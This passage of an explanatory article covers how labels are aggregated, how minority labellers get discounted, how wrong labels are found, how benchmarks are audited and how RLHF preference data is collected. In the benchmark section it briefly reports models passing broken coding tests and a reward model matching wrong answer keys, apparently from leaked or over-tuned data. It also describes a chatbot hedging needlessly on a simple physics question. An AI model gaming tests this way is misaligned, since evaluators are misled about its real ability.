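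The algorithm also beats majority vote in some tests with real labellers. Paun and colleagues compared them on four datasets. They tied on two, and the algorithm did two points better on a third. On the fourth, which came from an online language game, the algorithm got 94 per cent right and majority vote 88 per cent. A few skilled players had supplied most of the game's labels, and many weaker players the rest. Some players had confessed to spamming, for example by nearly always choosing the most common class. Such answers don't affect the algorithm's results, because they are equally likely whatever the truth is and so cancel out.

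But the algorithm can fail badly. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 50 per cent on a dataset with two equally common classes, where majority vote scored 89 per cent, and 10 per cent on one with ten, where majority vote scored 71 per cent. The algorithm's scores are close to random guessing, which suggests a problem with the fitting rather than with the idea of weighting labellers. A team with no known answers to check against might not notice the failure, so Zhao's advice to always report the majority vote as well is sensible.

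Zhao also notes that the algorithm assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, behave the same way throughout the job, and find every item equally hard. If B and C share a misleading guideline, for instance, the algorithm counts their matching mistakes as separate pieces of evidence. It also assumes that every item has one true label.

### How weighting can discount a minority

Without known answers, the algorithm can estimate a labeller's accuracy only by comparing their labels with everyone else's. Suppose most of the forum's labellers don't speak a certain dialect and mistake its friendly insults for hatred, while the few who speak it call these posts harmless. Outsiders form the majority on most panels, so the algorithm starts by treating most of these posts as hateful. It might then estimate that dialect speakers mislabel 40 per cent of hateful posts and 5 per cent of harmless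 ones, and that outsiders mislabel 5 per cent of both.

Two dialect speakers then call a post harmless, and one outsider calls it hateful. If 30 per cent of posts are hateful, the calculation is:

- hateful: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0456
- harmless: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0316

The algorithm puts the probability that the post is hateful at 59 per cent, so it rejects the label given by the two people who understood the post. A majority vote would have kept their label. The same weighting rightly let A outweigh B and C. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether people who often dissent are careless or know something the others don't, and more labels from the same mix of people would only make the algorithm more confident.

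*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a model that estimates a separate label for each group of labellers while discounting spam. The model could preserve the dialect speakers' answer if the forum knew which labellers they were. But the forum would have to choose the groups in advance, and the model could still miss a minority within one of them.

Ordinary majority votes can also make some classes rarer. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied two collections of posts labelled for sexism. One has 11 detailed classes, five of which the researchers identified as easy for labellers to overlook, such as dehumanisation and backhanded compliments. These five made up 10.9 per cent of the labels when a majority vote decided, 12.0 per cent when experts decided, and 26.1 per cent when the researchers kept the label that the fewest people had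 chosen.

A rule that picks the least popular label will produce more rare classes, whether or not they are right. The researchers therefore examined 100 disagreements from each collection. In the two-class collection, they judged that 69 per cent reflected a justifiable view, such as reading a compliment about women's delicacy as sexist. By that judgement, the other 31 per cent were noise, so keeping every minority label would also preserve many mistakes.

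The choice of rule mattered more once the researchers trained models. In the test data for the two-class collection, 31 per cent of posts were sexist by majority vote and 34 per cent by the minority rule. One model classified 28 per cent of posts as sexist when trained on majority labels and 49 per cent when trained on minority labels.

### Keeping every label

Developers can also train a model on soft labels, which record a share or probability for each class, instead of choosing a single label. If two labellers call a post hateful and one calls it harmless, the usual hard label is "hateful". A soft label records 67 per cent hateful and 33 per cent harmless, and training pushes the model's output towards those figures instead of 100 per cent hateful. Zhao points out that the usual training formula already works with such targets, so the change takes one line of code.

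A soft label can be either an estimated probability or a share of votes. If the Dawid–Skene algorithm gives a figure of 63 per cent, that is the estimated chance that the one true answer is "hateful". Counting votes might instead give 67 per cent, the share of labellers who chose "hateful", without assuming that there is one true answer. Developers should record which they used. Vote shares from three people are also very rough. If a large population is evenly divided over a post, a random panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

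Developers can also model the labellers. Xu and Jurgens describe systems in which one network processes the text and a separate output predicts each person's label. This takes a lot of computation with thousands of labellers, many of whom may have labelled only a few items. Newer systems instead represent each person by a short list of numbers, so one network can predict everyone's labels.

Belay and colleagues group labellers by how often they agree, and train a model on each group's labels. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this generally worked better than using the majority vote or modelling each person separately. However, they scored the models against majority labels, so their results show that grouping helps to predict what most labellers would say, but not that the models represent minorities better.

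Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022. A model learns to predict how individual labellers would vote. Whoever runs the system then chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance how many members should be women or Black, and the system combines the predicted votes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the jury altered 14 per cent of decisions about toxic comments. The method lets outsiders see and dispute whose views count. But it needs personal information about the labellers, and background often predicts an individual's judgment poorly, as the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues showed.

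### The case against a single ground truth

*The Consensus Trap* makes the broadest case for keeping disagreement. It analyses 346 papers in which labelling was a substantial part of the work, selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. Like Högberg and colleagues, it argues that people construct ground truth, and adds that majority voting silences minorities where no universal answer exists. It also rejects treating labellers as "noisy sensors", faulty instruments whose differences statisticians should remove. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha encourage this treatment, because a manager can raise the score by removing people who dissent.

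The dialect example supports part of this argument by showing that a method designed to remove error can also remove knowledge. But the review can't show how often this happens. Of its 346 papers, 256 come from three conferences on how people use technology, work together through it or are treated unfairly by it. Only 18 come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference whose papers the reviewers filtered more strictly. Also, not all disagreement is valuable, since some labellers contradict themselves.

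The review also recommends letting labellers explain their reasons and discuss hard cases. It cites research from conflict zones, where disagreement about hate speech can reach 71 per cent and local experts can supply context that a label alone leaves out. In a discussion, one person's knowledge can improve the group's answer, but a confident speaker could also persuade the others of a wrong one. A team can guard against that by keeping the labels people gave before they talked.

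Munir and colleagues acknowledge that many AI teams resist diverse panels for fear that subjective labels will make results hard to reproduce. They also note that companies tend to treat data work as low-status, which leaves little reason to document dissent.

### The border between hateful and offensive

The HateXplain dataset contains 20,148 posts, and three crowdworkers labelled each one hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the workers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these, or 42.6 per cent, the workers split between "hateful" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal".

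This is a large share for the boundary between just two labels, although most of the disagreements still involved "normal". Workers disagreed on 68 per cent of the posts whose final label was "offensive", compared with 51 per cent for "hateful" and 36 per cent for "normal". This may be partly because "offensive" is the middle class, so a worker who disagrees with it can choose either a milder or a more severe label.

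The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the researchers could check for careless reading. For each pair of workers who had chosen different sides of the border, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.3 for 73 per cent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the highlighting of pairs who disagreed overlapped about as much as that of pairs who agreed. Many workers had evidently noticed the same words but placed the border differently. The dataset doesn't include the workers' backgrounds, so the study can't show whether culture or individual judgment explains the difference.

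The researchers then trained the language model BERT in three ways. The last column of the table gives each model's average confidence when it misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive.

| Training method | Accuracy, workers agreed | Accuracy, workers disagreed | Confidence when wrong at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
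| A separate output for each worker, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't fix the problem, and that dataset makers must change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because they count only the majority label as correct, so a model that gives a dissenting worker's answer scores lower even if that answer is just as reasonable. Averaging the separate outputs also combines the workers' views again, as the researchers acknowledge, and can hide a minority view that the model had learned to predict.

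The fall in confidence is more informative. When a model gives a doubtful answer with 50 per cent confidence, moderators have a reason to check the post themselves, which they may not have at 71 per cent. For future datasets, the researchers suggest rating harm from 1 to 5 and recruiting labellers from the communities that the posts target. They add that this work exposes people to abuse of their own group, so it should be voluntary and well paid, with mental health support.

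### When majority vote is the best rule

Purificato and colleagues studied when no other method can beat a majority vote. They compared it with an ideal rule that uses the exact frequency of each class and of each type of labelling mistake. In the simplest case, there are two classes and an odd number of labellers, who all make mistakes independently and at the same rate. Majority vote then matches the ideal rule on every item if and only if that error rate is below the share of items in the rarer class.

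Opposite votes from equally good labellers cancel out, so a vote of two to one, or five to four, leaves a single vote. If each labeller's error rate is *e*, this vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by (1 − *e*)/*e*. Suppose 30 per cent of posts are hateful and each labeller is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The odds that a post is hateful start at 30 to 70, and one remaining vote for "hateful" multiplies them by four, to 120 to 70, so the majority is probably right. If only 10 per cent of posts are hateful, the odds start at 10 to 90, and the same vote raises them only to 40 to 90. The post is then more likely to be harmless, even though most labellers called it hateful.

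The condition is more complicated for labellers who make one kind of mistake more often than the other, and it also depends on the number of labellers. The researchers extend the result to labellers whose accuracy varies slightly, and to some cases with two groups or more classes. They don't cover labellers who tend to answer wrongly.

One real dataset fits the simple case, with two equally common classes, 20 labels per item, and labellers who are right about 64 per cent of the time. Majority vote recovered 94.2 per cent of the correct labels, the same as an estimate of the ideal rule. On another dataset, where only 22 per cent of items were in the rarer class and labellers did little better than chance, majority vote recovered 74.0 per cent and the estimated ideal rule recovered 78.4 per cent.

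The result is a good reason to use majority vote for factual questions when the labellers are similar and the classes are balanced. "Optimal" here means that no other rule would do better with the same labels, but the combined labels may still be inaccurate. In one simulation, majority vote and the ideal rule both scored 78.5 per cent. The proof also assumes that each item has one correct answer, so it doesn't address the objection that some items have more than one. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which may not be true for a forum.

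### Acting on one answer

A filter has to delete a post or leave it up, however many labels its makers have kept. Even a jury system combines its predicted votes into one decision. Chatbot developers face the same problem when they average people's preferences between answers.

Keeping the labels separate until then is still useful, because the best cut-off depends on the consequences. If leaving a hateful post up does twice as much harm as deleting a harmless one, the forum should delete any post with more than a one-in-three chance of being hateful, since at exactly one in three the expected harm is the same either way. This calculation suits questions with a true answer. When members hold different views, the forum has to decide how many of them must object before it deletes a post. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a live stream that tolerates no sexism might act on a minority's view,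 while a large social network might wait for a majority.

Instead of deleting a disputed post or leaving it alone, the forum could also put a warning on it, hide it until a reader clicks, or ask a moderator who knows the community. Each option takes time or inconveniences readers, so a forum with millions of posts can have a moderator review only some of them.

To leave these choices open, dataset makers need to publish every individual label, with an anonymous code for each labeller. Another forum can then apply a stricter cut-off or test whether a few people consistently dissent, which is impossible if the dataset contains only the majority's answer. Belay and colleagues found that datasets with individual labels are still scarce, particularly in languages other than English.

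## Finding wrong labels and knowing what they do to a model

A label can be wrong even when every labeller chose it. Researchers call the wrong labels in a dataset "label noise". The noise is random if the mistakes are unrelated to the items' content, and systematic if they follow a pattern. A few systematic mistakes can harm a model more than many random ones.

### Two groups with the same behaviour

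Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts from each of two groups of forum members, and 100 posts in each group are toxic. If tired labellers get a random 10 per cent of labels wrong, they miss 10 toxic posts in each group and mark 90 harmless ones as toxic. The recorded rate of toxic posts rises from 10 to 18 per cent in both groups, so the errors don't teach a model to treat the groups differently.

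Now suppose the labellers label all of the first group's posts correctly, but mark 10 per cent of the second group's harmless posts as toxic. The recorded rates are 10 per cent for the first group and 19 per cent for the second. Only 90 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, compared with 200 before, yet a model trained on them learns a difference between the groups that does not exist.

The effect on members also depends on which 90 posts the labellers got wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, most harmless posts of every kind still have the right label, and a filter that deletes only posts the model rates as probably toxic will leave them up. If all 90 are friendly insults in the second group's dialect, the model learns to rate such insults as toxic, and the filter will delete nearly all of them.

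### How much random noise training tolerates

Models can learn from data even when most of the labels are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled pictures of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and still trained a model that was more than 90 per cent accurate. About 11 per cent of the pictures of a seven had the label "seven", and about 10 per cent had each of the other labels. That small difference was enough because the model had so many examples.

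*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's tolerance of wrong labels also depends on how long training lasts. In one test, 58 per cent of the labels on a set of small pictures were wrong at random. After two passes through the data, the model disagreed with 61 per cent of the labels, which suggests that it had mostly learned the right classes. After 40 passes it disagreed with only 2 per cent, because it had memorised the wrong labels too. Across 22 noisy settings, removing the labels that the paper's method flagged and training again raised accuracy on new pictures by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of pictures at random did not help.

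People's mistakes are less scattered than this. In a set of pictures with 100 classes in 20 related groups, people who chose the wrong class picked one from the right group 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent if they had picked a wrong class at random. When labellers keep choosing the same wrong class for similar pictures, that label can become more common than the right one, and the model then learns the mistake from extra examples.

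*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an extreme case in a large collection of scanned business documents. The collection includes 494 pages with the words "image not available", and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels. Every model classified all 54 "image not available" pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that had other labels.

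### Confident learning, step by step

Checking every label by hand is slow, so dataset makers often use a program to pick out suspicious ones. A widely used method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and others set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It looks for items whose label a trained model confidently rejects:

1. Split the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them, and use it to estimate the probability of each class for every item in the fourth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. These are called out-of-sample predictions.
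2. For each class, take the items with that label and average the probabilities that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches two thresholds, choose the more probable class. When the result differs from the label, the item is a suspected swap.
4. Count the suspected swaps for each pair of classes, and use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong.
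5. Send about that many items to human reviewers, starting with those where the given label looks least probable compared with another class.

Here is how steps 2 and 3 work on six posts.

| Post | Label | Probability of "hateful" | Probability of "harmless" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur against a religion | Hateful | 0.90 | 0.10 | Counts as hateful |
| A call to drive out migrants | Hateful | 0.80 | 0.20 | Counts as hateful |
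| A recipe for lentil soup | Hateful | 0.10 | 0.90 | Suspected swap |
| A question about train times | Harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | Counts as harmless |
| A sarcastic remark about a church | Harmless | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not counted |
| A friendly insult within a group | Harmless | 0.75 | 0.25 | Suspected swap |

The threshold for "hateful" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60, and the threshold for "harmless" is (0.95 + 0.45 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.55. The model rates the remark about the church as more likely hateful than harmless, but the probability it gives "hateful" is 0.55, below the 0.60 threshold, so the post doesn't count as a swap. Reviewers then check the two suspect labels. They correct the label on the recipe, which was a slip, and keep the label on the friendly insult, because the forum's rules allow jokes within a group. A program that changed both labels automatically would have made the label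 on the insult wrong.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. That is often reasonable, since labellers are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. But the assumption fails if the harmless posts that labellers get wrong are mainly in one dialect. If they label nearly all friendly insults in that dialect "hateful", the mistake appears in all four parts of the dataset. Each model then learns it from three parts, and its predictions match the wrong labels in the fourth.

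### Errors in ten famous test sets

Many later audits build on *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or each of a random sample in the two largest sets. The workers saw the original label and the model's suggestion, and could choose either, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it.

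About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Wrong labels made up at least 3.3 per cent of a dataset on average, from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10 per cent for a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet's set of 50,000 test pictures, the program flagged 5,440 labels and the workers rejected 2,916 of them, nearly 6 per cent of the set. Flagging saved the workers from looking at almost nine tenths of the pictures.

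These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only what the program had flagged. To find out what it had missed, experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures and 934 flagged ones. They found a problem with 16 per cent of the unflagged labels and 41 per cent of the flagged ones, which brings the estimate for the whole set close to 20 per cent. But for most of the unflagged pictures with a problem, two labels were both right. If we count only labels with one clear replacement, the experts' figures imply that about 5 per cent are wrong.

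Correct labels that are flagged as errors often belong to unusual pictures. The program flagged a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Developers who delete flagged items without checking them would therefore lose some of the examples a model most needs.

### A complete check of 400,000 documents

Confident learning does much worse when many labels are wrong in the same way. Larson and Leach studied RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from the files of American tobacco companies, in 16 classes such as letter, memo and invoice. Its makers never published definitions of the classes, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

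In the test set, 11.8 per cent of the 40,000 labels were wrong or remained doubtful. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the same pages with 11 different models. Depending on the model, it estimated that between 2.0 and 6.0 per cent of the labels were wrong, and it flagged only 10 to 23 per cent of the labels that the reviewers had rejected or doubted. The most accurate model produced the lowest estimate and flagged the fewest of these labels, because it had learned the dataset's patterns best, including its labelling errors. For example, when reviewers gave a "letter" a new label, that label was "memo" 84 per cent of the time, and a model that has learned this confusion is unlikely to flag such pages.

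The figure of 11.8 per cent depends partly on the new definitions. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. If they had chosen "invoice", different labels would have counted as wrong. Several reviewers labelled the same 1,500 pages and disagreed about some of them, with an agreement of 0.74 after correcting for chance.

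Still, the errors affected the models. The best published accuracy on this test is 98.8 per cent. The reviewers rejected 4,317 of the 40,000 labels, not counting the doubtful ones, so a model with that score must have reproduced nearly nine tenths of the rejected labels. A model can do this by reading the identification codes that lawyers stamped on the pages, since neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same class. Larson and Leach erased the codes and tested models that work from the image alone. Accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points on pages whose labels the reviewers found doubtful or could not replace with a single right class, but by only 2 to 4 points on the other pages.

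Training on corrected labels helped most with documents from outside the original collection. One model, LayoutLMv3, improved from 84 to 97 per cent on 1,002 such pages, mainly because it could now recognise handwritten ones. On the original collection, with the test labels also corrected, its score rose by less than 3 points.

### Checking the tests for chatbots and coding agents

A benchmark is a standard test that developers use to compare models. In a benchmark for chatbots, the answer key serves as the labels, and in one for programming, a hidden program often checks whether the work is right. Several audits in 2026 used AI models to find faults in both.

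The broadest of these audits is Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). An AI agent read the instructions, answers and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and had to cite evidence for every fault. It reported a major fault in 25.7 per cent of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13 per cent in mathematics to 42 per cent in safety. Many of these faults were unclear instructions or missing software rather than wrong answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings and confirmed 73 per cent fully and another 18 per cent partly. The sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks, so the reports on the others may be more or less reliable. The agent also missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had fixed without seeing the agent's results.

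Another way to find wrong labels is to compare the answers of stronger and weaker models. Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones when the question is sound, but less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. For each question they fitted two curves, one that assumes the best possible model always matches the key and one that assumes it never does, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. One flagged question asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to lead meetings.

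An AI model judged 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious keys to be wrong. It combined the judgments of several strong models, so the figure mostly measures whether AI models agree with one another. Stanford AI Lab has better evidence. It also searched for odd answer patterns, but had human experts check the results. The experts confirmed problems in up to 84 per cent of the 50 most suspicious questions, depending on the benchmark.

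Tests written by leading experts contain errors too. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take researchers hours or days. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 in the repaired version it released in June. Such errors can mislead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair to a problem that several models had answered correctly as printed, although the printed version contained a mistake.

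SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In one of these tasks, the instructions asked for a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

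OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. By then, the best models had passed 587 tasks (80.3 per cent). By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so these models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete work. In other cases, a model may have guessed what a faulty test required, or seen it in training.

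### How wrong test labels reverse a ranking

Wrong labels in a test set can change the ranking of models if some models reproduce the errors more than others. Suppose a test has two classes and 40 of its 1,000 posts are mislabelled.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 960 sound posts | 900 | 915 |
| Matches with the 40 wrong labels | 35 | 5 |
| Score with the original labels | 93.5% | 92.0% |
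| Score with corrected labels | 90.5% | 95.0% |

Model B does better on both the correctly labelled posts and the mislabelled ones, but Model A scores higher when tested against the original labels because it makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

Northcutt and colleagues tested whether correcting wrong labels changes the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the whole test set left the ranking largely unchanged. They then scored the models only on the mislabelled pictures that had a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The researchers suspect that large models learn the patterns in labelling errors more closely. But part of the reversal may come from how they chose the pictures. They used ResNet-50 to find the errors, and ResNet-18, a close relative,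 is likely to predict the same labels.

With the original labels in RVL-CDIP, LayoutLMv3 beat a much simpler model by 94.8 to 93.1 per cent. Correcting only the test labels put the simpler model ahead, by 94.8 to 94.6. When Larson and Leach also trained both models on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, by 97.5 to 97.1. The last two gaps are small enough that they could change from one training run to the next, but the original labels had made LayoutLMv3's lead look much clearer.

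Model rankings can change more when a test is small or very faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 exam questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 had faults. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send army teams to West Africa to prevent Ebola. On the sound virology questions alone, the model Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. But only 43 questions remained, so a model that answers 80 per cent of such questions correctly could easily score 6 percentage points higher or lower by luck. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 went from third-lowest to second on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the test was revised. Many of the faults were in the grading program, which could reject "$4.00" when the listed answer was "4".

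Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has been fitted too closely to a test, because it matches them unusually often. Land and Bikel found that one reward model agreed with 78 per cent of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. They suspect that test questions had leaked into its training data, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

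### When the AI auditor is wrong

An AI auditor can make a test worse while appearing to clean it. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 labels are wrong, and the auditor disagrees with 80 labels. It is right about 40 of them, but the other 40 are on friendly insults in a dialect that it misreads. If the developers accept all 80 changes, the test still has 50 wrong labels, but 40 of them are now on posts by speakers of that dialect. The auditor's score on the test rises from 92 to 100 per cent, although it is right about only 95 per cent of the posts.

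Land and Bikel's method carries a similar risk. If the strongest models have all learned the same error, their answers will differ from a correct key, and the method will flag that key. Using several models gives little protection when their training data overlap. Finding a wrong label is also easier than correcting it. In the settings Li and colleagues tested, their method proposed the true class for 39 to 93 per cent of the wrong labels.

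Human review helps only if the reviewers are free to disagree with the machine. On the same flagged ImageNet pictures, online workers accepted the model's suggestion as the right label 25 per cent of the time and experts 18 per cent. The experts spent 67 seconds on a picture, compared with the workers' 5, and more often said that neither label fitted. Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known a better answer than the two on the screen. One sensible precaution, which OpenAI took, is to have reviewers judge each task themselves before they read the AI's analysis. Another is to mix unflagged items in with the flagged ones, so that reviewers don't expect every label to be wrong.

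Finding some faults also requires a reviewer with local knowledge. A native speaker who checked a Thai exam for Stanford AI Lab found questions whose answers depended on cultural norms, and places where a scanning program had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three.

### How many labels to re-check

This table shows what we can conclude about a dataset's labels, with 95 per cent confidence, from a random sample in which one label in twenty is wrong. The results apply to a dataset of any size.

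| Labels checked | Wrong labels found | Likely error rate in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 400 | 20 | 3% to 8% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4% to 6% |

If reviewers check 300 labels and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. A team with a limited budget can proceed like this:

1. Write down what counts as a wrong label. Give reviewers separate answers for items that fit several classes and items that fit none.
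2. Draw about 400 items at random from the whole test set, whether or not a program has flagged them. Have two people label each item without seeing the existing label, and a third settle their disagreements.
3. Draw extra items from every group of people that matters, and sample each label separately.
4. Run confident learning or another detector, and have people review the items it flags.
5. Work out the error rate for each part of the data, then weight it by that part's share of the whole.
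6. Correct the test labels before the training labels, keep the originals, and publish the models' scores on both versions.

The extra sampling in step 3 would reveal the systematic noise in the forum with two groups. A random sample of 400 posts would contain about 18 wrong labels, which reviewers might mistake for ordinary carelessness. In the second group, however, 90 of the 190 posts labelled toxic are harmless. If reviewers checked 30 posts labelled toxic from each group, they would find about 14 mistakes in the second group and none in the first.

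Step 5 prevents a different error. In the MMLU review, experts found faults in more than 9 per cent of the questions they checked, but they had checked as many questions from small subjects as from large ones. Weighting the subjects by size lowered the estimate for the whole benchmark to 6.5 per cent.

The margins in the table cover only random sampling error. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate at 8.1 per cent from a sample of 16,000 training pages, with a margin of about 0.4 points. The full review later found 9.0 per cent, counting errors the same way. They suggest that people who read an entire class see more of its borderline cases and notice patterns that a sample is too small to show.

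## Collecting human preferences to train chatbots

Some requests, such as writing a birthday message to a colleague, have no single correct answer. For these requests, developers train the chatbot on people's choices between answers. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the recorded choices preference data.

### From choices to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes what became the standard procedure:

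1. Labellers write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and labellers rank them. Ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.
3. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a request and an answer, and produces a single number, the reward.
4. The chatbot answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no new human labels.

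The reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

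Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer A to B. The formula gives a probability of 0.60 when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. Training produces this gap because it minimises the average penalty, where the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. The average penalty is 0.673 at a gap of 0.405, 0.693 at a gap of zero, and 0.927 at a gap of 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent of labellers choosing A.

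The reward model has recorded the split accurately, but a chatbot that only maximises reward will answer A every time, as it would if the labellers had split 51 to 49. In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, training then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward), where a higher β means a weaker penalty. If A and B started out equally likely, the chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, 88 per cent when β is 5, and 98 per cent when β is 10. The choice of β therefore affects how often users see B, which 40 per cent of labellers preferred.

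The reward also doesn't show why the labellers split. Perhaps 60 of them firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or perhaps 20 firmly prefer A and the other 80 have no view and choose at random. A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's in both cases, although the labellers firmly disagree only in the first.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance website Upwork to compare a model's answers to about 33,000 requests. The contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive requests and how often they agreed with the researchers. Training on human feedback made the model more useful to OpenAI's customers than making it 100 times larger did, and it took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original GPT-3.

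The researchers warned that the labellers were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the models or be affected by them. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Pairs of labellers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, but most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data don't show whether others would have disagreed.

The labels also reflected other people's preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Many of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

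When asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what it knew. If so, a more representative team of labellers given the same instructions might have produced the same hedging.

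### Who compares answers in 2026

Less is public about the platform workers and experts who do this work for today's leading models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that outsiders know little about who labels most reward datasets, apart from limited documentation of open ones. AI models now also make some of the comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) reviewed public reporting on the work in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The reporting describes teams concentrated in particular regions but rarely shows whether the people who rank answers also label violent or abusive material, or how contractors assign the tasks. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a current model's labellers are more representative than the 40 contractors of 2022.

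### Asking a wider range of people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to include more kinds of people. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The participants talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and scored the answers with a slider. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links each score to a profile of the person who gave it.

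The models' ranking depended on who scored them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random groups of 100 participants often favoured different models.

The researchers then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone in the United States. When the 100 were all men, their choice tended to suit people who were not men less well. When they were all White, their choice suited the whole population better on average than a representative group's choice did. But it suited non-White people worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

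The most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others. Random choice would give 25 per cent, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

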